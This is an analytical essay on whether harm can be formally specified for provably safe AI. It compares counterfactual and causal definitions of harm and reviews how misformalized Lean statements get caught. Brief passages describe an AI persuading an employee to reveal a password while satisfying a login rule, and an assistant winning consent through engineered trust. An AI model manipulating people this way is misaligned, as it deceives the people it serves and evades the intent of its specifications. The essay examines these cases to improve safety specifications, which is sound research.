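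*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to Dickson and to Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. It recommends the approach for AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology, and a commenter asked how anyone would write a specification that rules this out. One critic in the discussion dismissed specifying and verifying non-trivial safety properties as "risible". CompCert's correctness is not trivial, so the criticism is convincing only for properties of what AI systems do to the world. Someone else agreed that most of the proposals were immature but still thought AI could do a lot for software security. Hatfield-Dodds is broadly in favour of using AI to write verified software, but he denies that this can replace work on AI safety.

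His objection applies even to one of the easiest properties that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, that nobody can log in to a computer without the correct credentials. Engineers could state that rule faithfully and prove that the computer satisfies it. An AI system could still, without breaking the rule, persuade an employee to reveal a password and log in with it. To exclude that, somebody would have to specify which ways of persuading people are acceptable.

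## The view that harm is a different kind of problem

People who agree on every fact about a persuasive AI system may still disagree about whether it has harmed anyone. People rarely disagree in this way about misformalized theorems. Once someone points out that no polynomial satisfies the odd-coefficients line, nobody has a reason to defend it, because its intended meaning is clear. On this view, the lower-bound argument compares two different tasks, because experts can agree on what a theorem means even when someone formalizes it wrongly, but there is no such agreement about what counts as harm.

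An error rate from mathematics would then either understate the difficulty or fail to measure it at all. Suppose a hospital, a patients' group and a regulator each write a formal definition of harm that matches exactly what they intended. The rate of misformalization is zero, yet the three definitions forbid different treatments. If everyone accepts the regulator's authority, there is still a rate at which formalizers misstate what the regulator meant, and it is probably higher than the rate in mathematics. If nobody has that authority, there may be no fact about which definition is right. The 0.80 in the earlier calculation, for the chance that the informal statement of harm is right, would then be meaningless.

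How far this is true depends on what people disagree about when they try to define harm. Philosophers have long tried to define it, and *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes Ben Bradley's 2012 verdict that the notion is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that better-behaved notions should replace it. Lawmakers still use the notion, and the proposal for the European Union's AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times.

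### The simple account and two counterexamples

The usual starting point is the counterfactual comparative account, which Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe as the most widely accepted definition. An act harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not happened. Formally, an act *X* = *x* harms a person if there is an alternative *x*′ that meets three conditions:

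- C1: The act *x* happened and led to the outcome *o*.
- C2: If *x*′ had happened instead, the outcome would have been *o*′.
- C3: The person prefers *o*′ to *o*.

This is about as short as the buffer rule, and it handles ordinary cases well. If a driver runs over a pedestrian who would otherwise have walked home, the driver has harmed the pedestrian.

One of Bradley's counterexamples concerns preemption, in which one cause does damage that another would otherwise have done. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. Without the heart attack he would have died anyway, so *o* and *o*′ are the same and C3 fails. It follows that the heart attack did him no harm, which hardly anyone accepts.

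Preemption matters for machines too. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a camp it cannot clearly identify. Two camps are close together, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugees. They would have died anyway, so on the simple account the drone harmed none of them.

The other standard counterexample is failure to benefit. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so all three conditions hold and Batman counts as having harmed him. By the same reasoning, everyone harms many people all the time by not giving them things.

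A safety specification built on the simple account would therefore wrongly allow the drone's attack and wrongly forbid Batman from keeping his own golf clubs.

### A definition with a default

Beckers and colleagues try to repair both faults. They describe a situation with a causal model, a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of the variables that influence it. They work out what would have happened otherwise by replacing a variable's equation with a chosen value and recalculating every variable that depends on it.

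They then define what it means for *X* = *x*, rather than *X* = *x*′, to be an actual cause of one result rather than another:

- AC1: Both *X* = *x* and the result actually happened.
- AC2: There is a set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if one holds them at their actual values and changes *X* to *x*′, the other result happens instead.
- AC3: *X* contains nothing superfluous. If *X* combines several events, no smaller combination would satisfy AC2.

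If the set in AC2 is empty, the condition is the familiar "but-for" test, under which the result would not have happened without the cause. The definition handles preemption by allowing other variables to be held fixed.

The definition of harm adds a utility *u* for each outcome, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and a default utility *d*. The act *X* = *x*, with outcome *o*, harms a person if there is an alternative *x*′ for which two conditions hold:

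- H1: *u*(*o*) < *d*, so the person ends up below the default.
- H2: *X* = *x* rather than *x*′ caused *o* rather than some outcome *o*′, and *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o*′).

The harm is "strict" if the following condition also holds:

- H3: *u*(*o*) ≤ *u*(*o*″), where *o*″ is the outcome that *x*′ would have led to with nothing held fixed.

For the heart attack, the model needs variables for the heart attack (*H*), the cannonball hitting the body (*C*), death from the heart attack (*S*), death from the cannonball (*K*) and death from either cause (*D*):

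```
S = H
K = C and not S
D = S or K
```

The cannonball did not kill Batman, so *K* is false. If one keeps *K* false and removes the heart attack, *S* and *D* become false and Batman lives. AC2 is satisfied, and the heart attack caused his death. If the default is being alive, H1 and H2 both hold and the heart attack harmed him. By the same calculation, the drone harmed the refugees.

In the golf clubs example, H2 holds as before, since Batman's decision caused Robin to go without. Whether H1 holds depends on the default. If the default is that Robin has no clubs, his utility equals *d* rather than falling below it, so Batman has not harmed him. But suppose Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Robin, his caddy of many years, at the start of every season. Then the default is plausibly that Robin has clubs, in which case Batman has harmed him by keeping them.

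These two repairs are quite different. Everyone who hears about the cannonball agrees on the verdict, and Beckers and colleagues found a formula that gives it. The simple account had failed to give an agreed answer, much as the odd-coefficients line had. But nobody has found a formula for the default, and Beckers and colleagues don't offer one. They write that "reasonable people can disagree" about it, and count this as an advantage because it shows where the disagreement lies. Whether a diner harms a waiter by not tipping depends on whether the waiter could expect a tip, as he could in the United States but perhaps not in Europe. People have argued for much longer about the default that determines whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending her life.

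Courts might have to settle this problem in cases involving medical AI. Suppose a system that reads brain scans is more accurate than doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a doctor had read the scan and, as is likely, found the tumour. The hospital replies that using the system was the best available policy, so the death should be compared with outcomes possible under that policy. Both sides can accept the same causal model and still reach opposite conclusions about whether the system harmed the patient.

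People can also disagree about which alternatives to include. In another of the paper's examples, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into the safety fence, which injures its passenger, Bob, less severely than doing nothing would have. If the only options are the fence and doing nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob says that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved round the obstacle. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The manufacturer left the option out because it assumed that drivers need ten seconds to react, and the crash was eight seconds away.

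### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues measure how much harm an act does, and compare it with a default action instead of a default utility. If a decision-maker takes action *a* in circumstances *x* and the outcome is *y*, the harm is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*y*\* | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y*\*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

Here *ā* is the default action, *U* is the affected person's utility, and the sum runs over every outcome *y*\* that the default action might have produced. The probability accounts for what actually happened. The maximum means that only cases where the person would have been better off under the default count as harm, and a mirror-image formula measures benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default.

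Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent through an allergic reaction. In the model, three independent facts determine what happens to a patient:

- 50 per cent are robust and would recover untreated.
- 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1.
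- 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2.

Patients die on treatment 1 only if they are resistant and not robust, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Patients die on treatment 2 only if they are allergic, which also has a probability of 0.2. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80 per cent. But everyone who dies on treatment 1 would have died untreated, so its expected harm is 0. Half of those who die on treatment 2 were robust and would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, and their measure of harm explains this preference.

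They also prove a more general result about objectives that depend only on circumstances, actions and outcomes, including objectives learned from human feedback. Under mild conditions, for any such objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which pursuing it will cause needless harm, meaning that another action would have been at least as good on average and less harmful. If they are right, a list of bad outcomes cannot fully specify harm. The specification has to refer to what would have happened otherwise, so it depends on a causal world model.

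That dependence is a serious weakness, because no trial can give the same patient both a treatment and no treatment. A trial would show that 50 per cent survive untreated and 80 per cent survive on either treatment. With these figures, the harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. It is 0 if everyone who dies on the treatment would have died anyway, and 0.2 if all of them would have lived without it. The survival rates alone therefore cannot distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2.

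*Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a later paper with nearly the same title, contrasts this measure with "interventionist harm", which concerns the average utility of a population. Researchers can estimate averages without knowing how the same person would have fared under both options. By the interventionist definition, the two treatments are equally good, since they save the same number of people. So researchers disagree even about whether a definition of harm should distinguish between the treatments.

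### How much the default decides

In the example, Richens and colleagues take "no treatment" as the default action. They accept that no single default suits every situation, and leave the choice to whoever is asking. That choice can greatly change the amount of harm, even when the patient, the disease and the inaction are the same. Suppose a patient receives no treatment and dies. If a doctor ignored guidelines that required treatment 1, that treatment is the natural default. It would have saved the patient with a probability of 0.6, so the harm is 0.6. If a passer-by with no duty of care did nothing, the default is doing nothing and the harm is 0.

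Another possible standard is the best option available for each patient. Beckers and colleagues allow comparisons with any alternative, and Richens and colleagues object that treatment 1 then counts as harmful, because some patients who die on it would have lived on treatment 2. The model's probabilities show how much this changes:

| Choice | Survive | Die, but would have lived untreated | Die, but would have lived under some other choice |
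|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 16% |

With "no treatment" as the default, only treatment 2 does any harm. If we instead compare each option with the best alternative, the two treatments are equally harmful and doing nothing is by far the worst choice.

The two groups have traded further counterexamples. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare, terrible reaction. Following the guidelines seems the obvious default action, and an action does no harm compared with itself. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison and implies no moral approval, so anyone asking whether the drug harmed the patient should compare it with no drug. That answers the objection, but it also means that the formula yields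 no result until a person has decided which question to ask.

Richens and colleagues respond with the case of a drowning soldier. His officer can swim out to rescue him or stay on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will kill him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. Under the definition with a default utility, one can hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, imagine a rescue, and find that the soldier lives. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed him, although the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. The calculation is almost the same as for Batman's heart attack. Richens and colleagues consider the result about the officer wrong, even though the same method gives the right answer about the cannonball.

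The opposite problem arises when Alice steals money from Bob and Eve replaces it out of pity. If the default is what Bob had at the start, he does not end up below it, so H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless.

Richens and colleagues can get the intuitive answers in both cases because their full definition allows the user to ignore some causal paths. To show that Alice harmed Bob, the user leaves out the effect of her theft on Eve. They admit that the choice of which paths to ignore cannot be automatic. In one of their cases, a thief takes $1 from Bob and so prevents another thief from taking $2. In another, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have identical causal models, but people tend to say that the thief harmed Bob and that the shooter did not harm the captive. Richens and colleagues therefore count only the direct effect for the thief and all the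 effects for the shooter. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller an extra degree of freedom to tailor the result.

| Case | Simple account | Beckers and colleagues | Richens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack before the cannonball | No harm | Harm | Harm, if one counts only the direct effect |
| Keeping the golf clubs | Harm | No harm, if the default is having none | No harm, if the default is keeping them |
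| Officer who stays on the bank | No harm | Harm | No harm, if one counts all effects |
| Theft that someone else makes good | No harm | No harm, if the default is the original sum | Harm, if one counts only the direct effect |

Nearly every "if" in the table marks a choice that the formula leaves to a person. An engineer could translate either definition into a formal language without error and still have to make all of these choices.

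### Harm in a proposed safety specification

An appendix to the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues defines harm for use in safety specifications. The definition keeps the default utility and requires an alternative that would have led to a better outcome, but it uses the plain but-for test for causation. The appendix does note that the actual definition is more complicated. Halpern co-wrote both papers, so the change is presumably for brevity, but it brings back the cannonball problem. If a developer implemented the appendix as written, the drone that bombed the refugees would satisfy the specification.

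Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition "just a starting point" and admit that it would be hard to apply in a complex world model. The full test of causation might require too much computation. Beckers and colleagues show that deciding whether an event caused harm is intractable in general, but expect this to matter little because the models will have only a few variables. That expectation is reasonable for a lawsuit about one car crash, but much less so for a model of everything a powerful AI system might affect.

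Later researchers have mostly made progress by choosing problems with an obvious baseline. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers software that gives a human expert a shortlist of possible answers. The baseline is the expert working alone, and the software does harm when an expert who would have been right without it gets the answer wrong with it. Under certain assumptions, a developer can estimate or bound the average harm from existing data and keep it below a chosen limit. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids a fixed baseline by comparing pairs of actions. When one action is better than another on average, its harm rate is the share of people who do worse under it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) still divides formal definitions of harm into causal and counterfactual ones, and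 measures harm against a baseline decision.

A developer might try to avoid the choice by having a machine learn what people regard as harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that most kinds of data would fit several different sets of preferences, however much was collected. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that more information alone would not solve the problem, because the same recorded choice can come from a moral conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, he also argues that values such as liberty and mercy have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to discover.

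Berlin's claim is controversial, and a safety specification doesn't need a complete ranking of values. People who disagree about tipping can agree that nobody should poison a reservoir. The disputes over defaults matter most for an AI system that advises, persuades or treats people, and least for the catastrophes that provable safety is mainly meant to prevent. But people can agree on the verdict and still write an incorrect formula, as the drone example shows.

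### Revising the definition

One reply is that mathematicians have also had to argue about what their words mean. According to Euler's formula, a polyhedron's vertices minus its edges plus its faces equals 2, as in 8 − 12 + 6 for a cube. A solid shaped like a picture frame gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Mathematicians had to decide whether such a solid was a polyhedron, and eventually worked out how the formula changes with the number of holes. On this view, the definition of harm is at an earlier stage. There has been progress, too. Beckers and colleagues report that everyone now accepts that the but-for test is an inadequate definition of causation, because of cases like the cannonball.

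This is a good reply to anyone who thinks disagreement proves a concept hopeless, but a developer who wants to release a system next year cannot wait for philosophers to agree. The reply also assumes that the dispute can end as the one about polyhedra did. Mathematicians could keep both kinds of solid and prove a theorem about each, and nobody lost anything. One could likewise split harm into several precise notions, as Bradley recommends, but somebody would still have to decide which of them an AI system must avoid, and some people would be less well protected as a result.

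The concept may also change during the argument, whereas in mathematics the discovery of a new polyhedron does not alter the old ones. In Spizzirri's example, developers require an assistant to obtain its users' consent, by which they mean explicit approval. The assistant later becomes so good at building trust that users approve things they would once have refused. Deciding whether this still counts as consent requires a distinction that the developers did not need when they wrote the rule.

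### Erring on the side of caution

A specification can also be deliberately cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" conditions, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, a developer might require that an AI system have no incentive to influence the outside world. Such a specification forbids disputed cases along with clearly harmful ones, so nobody has to settle the disputes. People who define harm differently could all accept it, provided that everything it allows is harmless under each of their definitions. This is probably the best answer to the claim that harm cannot be specified because people disagree about what it is. The simple safety properties that engineers already verify work in much the same way.

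A cautious specification also forbids useful actions, sometimes life-saving ones. Suppose treatment 1 is unavailable and a medical system may never do anything that might leave a patient worse off than no treatment would. It must then withhold treatment 2. Out of 1,000 patients, this spares the 100 robust ones the treatment would have killed, but 400 others die who would have survived with it.

Richens and colleagues propose a softer rule, which subtracts *λ* times the expected harm from the expected utility, where *λ* represents how averse to harm the decision-maker is. Treatment 2 then scores 0.8 − 0.1*λ*, against 0.5 for no treatment, so the system should give it only if *λ* is below 3. In their study of doses of an antipsychotic drug, they use values of 10 and 100, either of which would rule out treatment 2. In that study, a slightly lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90 per cent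 while reducing the drug's effect by only 2 per cent. Here, the same caution would result in 300 more deaths per 1,000 patients. Choosing *λ* is a moral judgement of the same kind as choosing the default.

Caution also depends on having a safe alternative. Bob's car cannot satisfy a rule against injuring its passenger, because hitting the fence and hitting the stationary car would both injure him. If the rule covers only injuries that the car actively causes, Bob's car will do nothing and injure him more severely. A developer can often prevent such situations by making the car drive more slowly, but has to foresee them first.

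### Imposing several definitions together

Developers could also use several specifications at once, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, and require an AI system to satisfy every plausible definition of harm. A gap in one definition would then matter only if the others shared it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three definitions wrongly allows 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 per cent of harmful actions will satisfy all three. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose that AI systems could search for cases on which two candidate specifications differ. Such a search would presumably find a case like the cannonball quickly, and people could repair the faulty definition before anyone relied on it.

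The independence is doubtful, though. Both of the main definitions above depend on a causal model and a utility function, so both miss any harm the model leaves out. Combining definitions also rules out more acceptable actions. If each of the three wrongly forbids 10 per cent of acceptable actions, again independently, together they forbid 27 per cent.

In the worst case, such rules forbid every option. A rule against the death of any patient who would have lived untreated excludes treatment 2. A rule against the death of any patient who would have lived under some other choice excludes both treatments and doing nothing. A doctor who knew in advance which patients were robust, resistant or allergic could satisfy both rules, but in the example nobody can know this.

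Developers could relax the rules by allowing a small amount of harm under each definition, or by giving each definition a probability and limiting the average harm. Either way they have to choose numbers, and those numbers determine which definition prevails when definitions conflict. Spizzirri makes this objection to methods that keep several objectives separate. These methods can represent a disagreement about values without resolving it, but they only postpone the weighing until the system has to choose an action. Two developers could adopt the same definitions, formalize each one faithfully, and still build systems that treat the same patient differently because they chose different numbers.

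## How a wrong specification is found out

A developer who has chosen a definition of harm, with its default and its numbers, must still check whether the formal version matches that choice. Defenders of the lower bound doubt that anyone would notice a mistake in time, at least if it made the specification too weak. People who think careful formalizers do much better can reply that mathematicians regularly notice such mistakes, often by testing the statement against something else they know rather than by rereading it.

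### Tests for a new definition

Contributors who add a definition to *Formal Conjectures* are encouraged to test it by proving some simple facts about it. The collection has 2,144 such tests and 608 more general facts, which programmers call API statements. Together they make up 36.4 per cent of its statements, and nearly all have proofs. If the contributor who defined odd coefficients had tried to prove that 1 + 3*x* + 5*x*² satisfies the definition, the attempt would have failed and exposed the mistake.

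A test can miss an error if it uses the wrong example. In another repaired definition, a group (a set of elements that one can combine and invert) has "polynomial growth" if the number of elements one can build from at most *n* generators is never more than *C* × *n*ᵈ, for some constants *C* and *d*. The Lean version required this for every natural number *n*, including 0. One can build the identity element with no generators, so the count at *n* = 0 is 1, but *C* × 0ᵈ is 0 unless *d* = 0. If *d* = 0, the limit is *C* for every *n*, which only a finite group can satisfy. Testing the definition on a finite group would therefore not reveal the error.

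The whole numbers under addition should qualify, because the count from the generators 1 and −1 is 2*n* + 1, which is at most 3*n* when *n* is at least 1. The faulty definition excluded them, along with every other infinite group. Testing it on the whole numbers would have revealed the error, but testing it on a two-element group would not, since finite groups satisfy both the faulty definition and the correct one.

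Such tests also check only the definitions. A contributor can define every term correctly and still misplace a bracket in the conjecture. If the same person writes the definition and its tests, one misunderstanding can affect both.

Work on Erdős Problem 364 provides a much larger test. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice, as with 8, 9 and 25, and the conjecture is that no three consecutive numbers are all powerful. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴* (Mian and Siddique, 2026) uses the exact definition from *Formal Conjectures* to prove in Lean that no such triple exists below 10¹⁴. It also proves that the full conjecture implies this limited result, so the two statements are about the same thing.

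While proving their result, Mian and Siddique found seven pairs of odd powerful numbers that differ by 2, starting with 25 and 27. These are exactly the first seven pairs on a list that number theorists had already compiled. Mian and Siddique also compared their intermediate results with those of a separate Python program, in 3,524 batches. They wanted to prove the result without trusting anyone's search program, but their work is also good evidence that the formal definition of "powerful" is correct, because a wrong definition would very probably have given a different list.

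This kind of checking works because mathematicians know many facts about groups and powerful numbers independently of the Lean definitions. A wrong definition will go unnoticed only if it agrees with all of those facts.

### Searching for contradictions

A program can also look for values that make a statement false, or for assumptions that cannot all hold. Ammanamanchi and colleagues certified 79 counterexamples this way, and describe a combinatorics problem whose assumptions were contradictory. The problem concerned a sequence that repeats every *N* steps but not after any smaller number of steps. The Lean version did not exclude zero from those smaller numbers. Every sequence repeats after zero steps, so no sequence could satisfy the assumptions, and the statement was vacuously true.

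These searches take little compute, and a counterexample that Lean accepts proves the formal statement false. Weaker warnings, such as those about possible division by zero, need more sorting. On one benchmark, a language model reduced 427 findings to 277 without discarding any that the auditors had confirmed as real. The searches still miss formal statements that are true but don't express the intended claim.

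### What attempted proofs reveal

AI provers can find much less obvious faults. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof regularly tries to prove and disprove statements throughout *Formal Conjectures*, and reviewers also run it on new submissions. When people inspect the results by hand, they "primarily" find misformalizations. So when a prover settles a supposedly open problem, a likely explanation is an error in the formal statement. The prover may disprove a statement that is too strong, or find a suspiciously easy proof of one that is too weak.

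In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name that gives a language model a set of Lean tools and keeps it working until it succeeds or runs out of money. They tried it on 236 statements listed as open. It proved eight and exposed several misformalizations by finding short disproofs.

One of the disproved statements was a version of the Poincaré conjecture for smooth four-dimensional spaces. Mathematicians take for granted that these spaces are Hausdorff, meaning that any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. A line with two separate points at zero, for example, is not Hausdorff. The Lean version omitted this condition, so it covered spaces that meet the conjecture's other conditions but are not spheres. At about the same time, a contributor added the condition to the statement in the collection, with a Lean counterexample to the old version.

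Moalla and colleagues list other faults from their audit:

| Problem | Fault in the Lean statement | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős 507, on the smallest triangle among a set of points | Areas could be negative and corners could coincide | None; proofs of the old statement do not count |
| Green 16 | One number had to be the answer for every *N* | The answer may depend on *N* |
| Erdős 566 and 567 | It counted the edges of an arbitrary graph | Count the vertices of a complete graph |
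| Lam–Litt | A denominator could be zero at the starting point | Require it to be non-zero there |
| Written on the Wall II, 100 | It used a graph's own vertex degrees | Use those of the complementary graph |
| Written on the Wall II, 314 | It measured the graph's paths in the wrong way | Use the size of the largest induced path |

The system proved the last two only after these repairs, so they are two of its eight successes. Its detailed instructions told the model to attempt a disproof only if it had concrete evidence that the statement was false, and never merely because a proof seemed hard. The system may therefore have missed some false statements.

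A prover's failure can also suggest that the formal statement is wrong, if the original problem is known to have a solution. With GPT-5.5, the same system solved 670 of the 672 problems in a collection from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The collection's maintainers have since corrected the statement of one of the two remaining problems, and the system then solved it in seven of eight new attempts. It solved the other in only one of eight attempts, so that problem may simply be hard.

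A prover's failure to disprove a statement is only weak evidence that the statement was specified correctly. Four of the 100 statements in the frozen set from *Formal Conjectures* are unprovable as written, yet AlphaProof attempted the whole set ten times at each of two search budgets and disproved nothing.

Wrong specifications are even harder to detect when the problems are very hard. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 conjectures that experts would most like to see settled. After more than $220,000 of computation, GPT-6 Astra had resolved five. The failures on the other 63 suggest that their formal statements have no easy proof or disproof, which makes the crudest errors unlikely. But the model would also have failed if a formal statement had expressed a different, equally hard conjecture by mistake.

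### Errors in the written problem

Provers can also expose faults in the informal problem. Erdős Problem 918, as worded in its source, requires a huge infinite graph in which every subgraph of a certain infinite size needs infinitely many colours. No graph can qualify, because deleting all the edges from such a subgraph leaves a subgraph of the same size that needs only one colour. In an earlier paper, Erdős had required *at most* a certain infinite number of colours, which avoids the difficulty. Readers of the Erdős problems website noticed the trivial answer for ordinary subgraphs, and AlphaProof found a trivial answer for the narrower class of induced subgraphs.

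Sometimes a prover shows that one sentence contains several questions. Problem 741 refers to the "density" of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of numbers up to *N* that belong to it as *N* grows. If that share never approaches a single value, the set still has an upper and a lower density. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version with lower density is still open. They say the agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, but they consider only four of those problems unambiguously resolved.

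Problem 124 shows how a proof can test an assumption. The mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the formal statement to Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, which found a proof. The statement included an unintended hypothesis that made the theorem weaker than it should have been, but *Formal Conjectures* reports that Aristotle's proof did not rely on it. Anyone can check whether a proof needs a hypothesis by deleting the hypothesis and seeing whether Lean still accepts the proof. If it does, the proof establishes the stronger theorem.

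Ammanamanchi and colleagues give a different account, in which the formulation was weaker than Erdős intended and nobody noticed until Aristotle exploited this to find a trivial proof. Both accounts could be right if the question as written was easier than the one Erdős had in mind, since removing the extra hypothesis would not fix that. If so, the formal statement had two faults, and the proof depended on the easier question but not on the extra hypothesis.

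Problem 978 gained three conditions when people tried to formalize it. The original question was whether, for a polynomial *f* of degree *k*, the value *f*(*n*) is "(*k* − 2)-power-free" for infinitely many *n*. A value is (*k* − 2)-power-free if it is not divisible by *p*^(*k*−2) for any prime *p*. The added conditions are that *k* is greater than 3, *k* is not a power of two, and for every prime *p* there is some *n* for which *p*^(*k*−2) does not divide *f*(*n*).

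It is easy to see why the question needs the first and last of these. If *k* = 3, then *k* − 2 = 1, so *f*(*n*) must have no prime factors at all. It must therefore be 1 or −1, and a cubic polynomial takes those values only finitely often. For the last condition, consider this polynomial of degree 5:

*f*(*n*) = *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)(*n* + 4) + 8

The product of five consecutive whole numbers is always a multiple of 120, and therefore of 8. So *f*(*n*) is always a multiple of 8, which is 2³, and is never cube-free. The answer to the original question is "no" for this polynomial, but for a reason unrelated to what Erdős wanted to know. Requiring *f* to be irreducible would not have excluded the polynomial, because it doesn't factorise.

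A number theorist reading the original question would probably have assumed the last condition without noticing. The attempts to formalize the question were useful because Lean doesn't supply assumptions that a reader would.

### Comparing two versions

If two people formalize the same sentence independently, they can try to prove each version from the other. If they can't, that suggests at least one of them made a mistake. Andrew Sutherland's check on the Riemann hypothesis relied on the same idea, using known equivalent forms.

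Checking whether two formal versions of a theorem imply each other is worthless if the theorem is already known and the proof may use anything in the library. Any two true statements imply each other, since one can prove the second from the library and ignore the first. Poiroux and colleagues therefore stop their program's main proof method from using any library theorem, so that it has to use the other version. This restriction also makes the program miss correct translations, and its simplest form recognised only 30.9 per cent of them.

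Some of the difficulty comes from definitions that mathematicians treat as interchangeable but that somebody has to prove equivalent in Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give the example of a "perfect set", which an early benchmark defined as a closed set that equals its set of cluster points. A later version used Mathlib's own definition. Proving that two versions agree also cannot reveal an error they share, which is a real danger when the same language model writes both.

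Another method, back-translation, is to translate the formal statement into English and compare the result with the original problem. The unreliable automated judge in the miniF2F study used this method. Back-translation still has some promise because, as Poiroux and colleagues note, models translate from formal language into English better than the reverse.

Back-translation is weakest when a wrong formal statement looks right. A model would probably translate the faulty line about polynomials as "all coefficients of *f* are odd", which is what the contributor meant. The English would match the original sentence, even though no polynomial satisfies the formal line. It would be more useful to ask the model for a polynomial that satisfies the definition and have Lean check it.

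### What could test a definition of harm

The closest counterparts to test lemmas are cases on which people agree. The case of Batman's heart attack alone shows that the simplified definition in the appendix by Dalrymple and colleagues is too weak, and anyone can work this out on paper without building a drone. A developer could collect thousands of labelled cases and check every draft specification against them.

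However, verdicts about harm can conflict, while proven tests in mathematics cannot. People judge the thief who prevents a larger theft differently from the person who shoots a captive, although the two cases have identical causal models. No definition that depends only on the causal model and the utilities can therefore pass both tests. A failed test might mean that the definition is wrong, that the model leaves out something morally relevant, or that people's judgements are inconsistent.

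Experts can also label cases that ordinary people find hard to judge, such as whether a drug's side effects were worth risking. Their verdicts are most useful when they judge the case without seeing the definition, because a verdict from someone who already knows what the definition implies is not an independent test of it.

Simulation can produce cases that nobody thought to write down. A developer runs the AI system in a simulated environment and asks people to look for outcomes that satisfy the specification but seem harmful. Finding rare failures takes many runs. If the specification lets through a harmful outcome once in a million runs, 10,000 runs have about a 1 per cent chance of showing it, and reaching a 95 per cent chance takes about three million runs.

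Running more simulations will not reveal a harm if the simulator leaves out the way that harm occurs. A developer who uses the same world model for the simulation and the proof will miss the same things in both. Records of real accidents are therefore especially valuable, since nobody chose in advance which causes they could include. A developer can describe a past accident in the terms of the specification and check that the specification forbids it. If those terms cannot describe the accident, the world model is incomplete. But accident records don't cover kinds of catastrophe that have never happened.

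### Scoring specifications against faulty programs

Programmers can test a specification by introducing faults into copies of a correct program and counting how many of the faulty copies the specification rejects. They also check that it accepts the correct program, because a specification that rejects everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Suppose a program has to sort the list 3, 1, 2. There are 27 three-number lists that use only 1, 2 and 3, and 26 of them are wrong answers. The table shows how three possible specifications score.

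| Specification of the output | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| It is in increasing order, with repeats allowed | 9 | 65% |
| It is also required to have the same total as the input | 1 | 96% |
| It is in order and contains the same numbers, each as often as in the input | 0 | 100% |

The specification that scores 96 per cent accepts the list 2, 2, 2, so it would approve a program that replaces every number in the input list with the average, which is useless for sorting. A high score can hide a serious gap, because the score depends on which wrong answers the tester tries. If the tester had tried only lists in decreasing order, even the first specification would have looked nearly perfect.

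Fonseca and colleagues disabled IronFleet's safeguard against repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. Their disagreement with the developers showed that when a faulty program passes verification, the specification is wrong only if its author meant to exclude that fault.

For a specification of harm, plans that people agree are harmful would take the place of the faulty programs. A developer could ask doctors, engineers and security experts to devise such plans, then check whether the specification rejects every one. The share rejected would be evidence of how well the specification catches the kinds of harm those experts thought of, but much weaker evidence of how well it catches other kinds.

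### Does a weak specification give any warning?

People can detect that a safety specification is too weak before deployment. The definition that lets the drone bomb the refugees fails an obvious test, and a deliberately introduced fault exposed what IronFleet's specification left out.

It seems largely true that a specification that is too weak goes unnoticed unless somebody looks for the problem. If a specification is too strong, the developer may be unable to prove that the system meets it, or users may complain that the system can't do ordinary work. If it is too weak, the proof succeeds and the system appears to work normally, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

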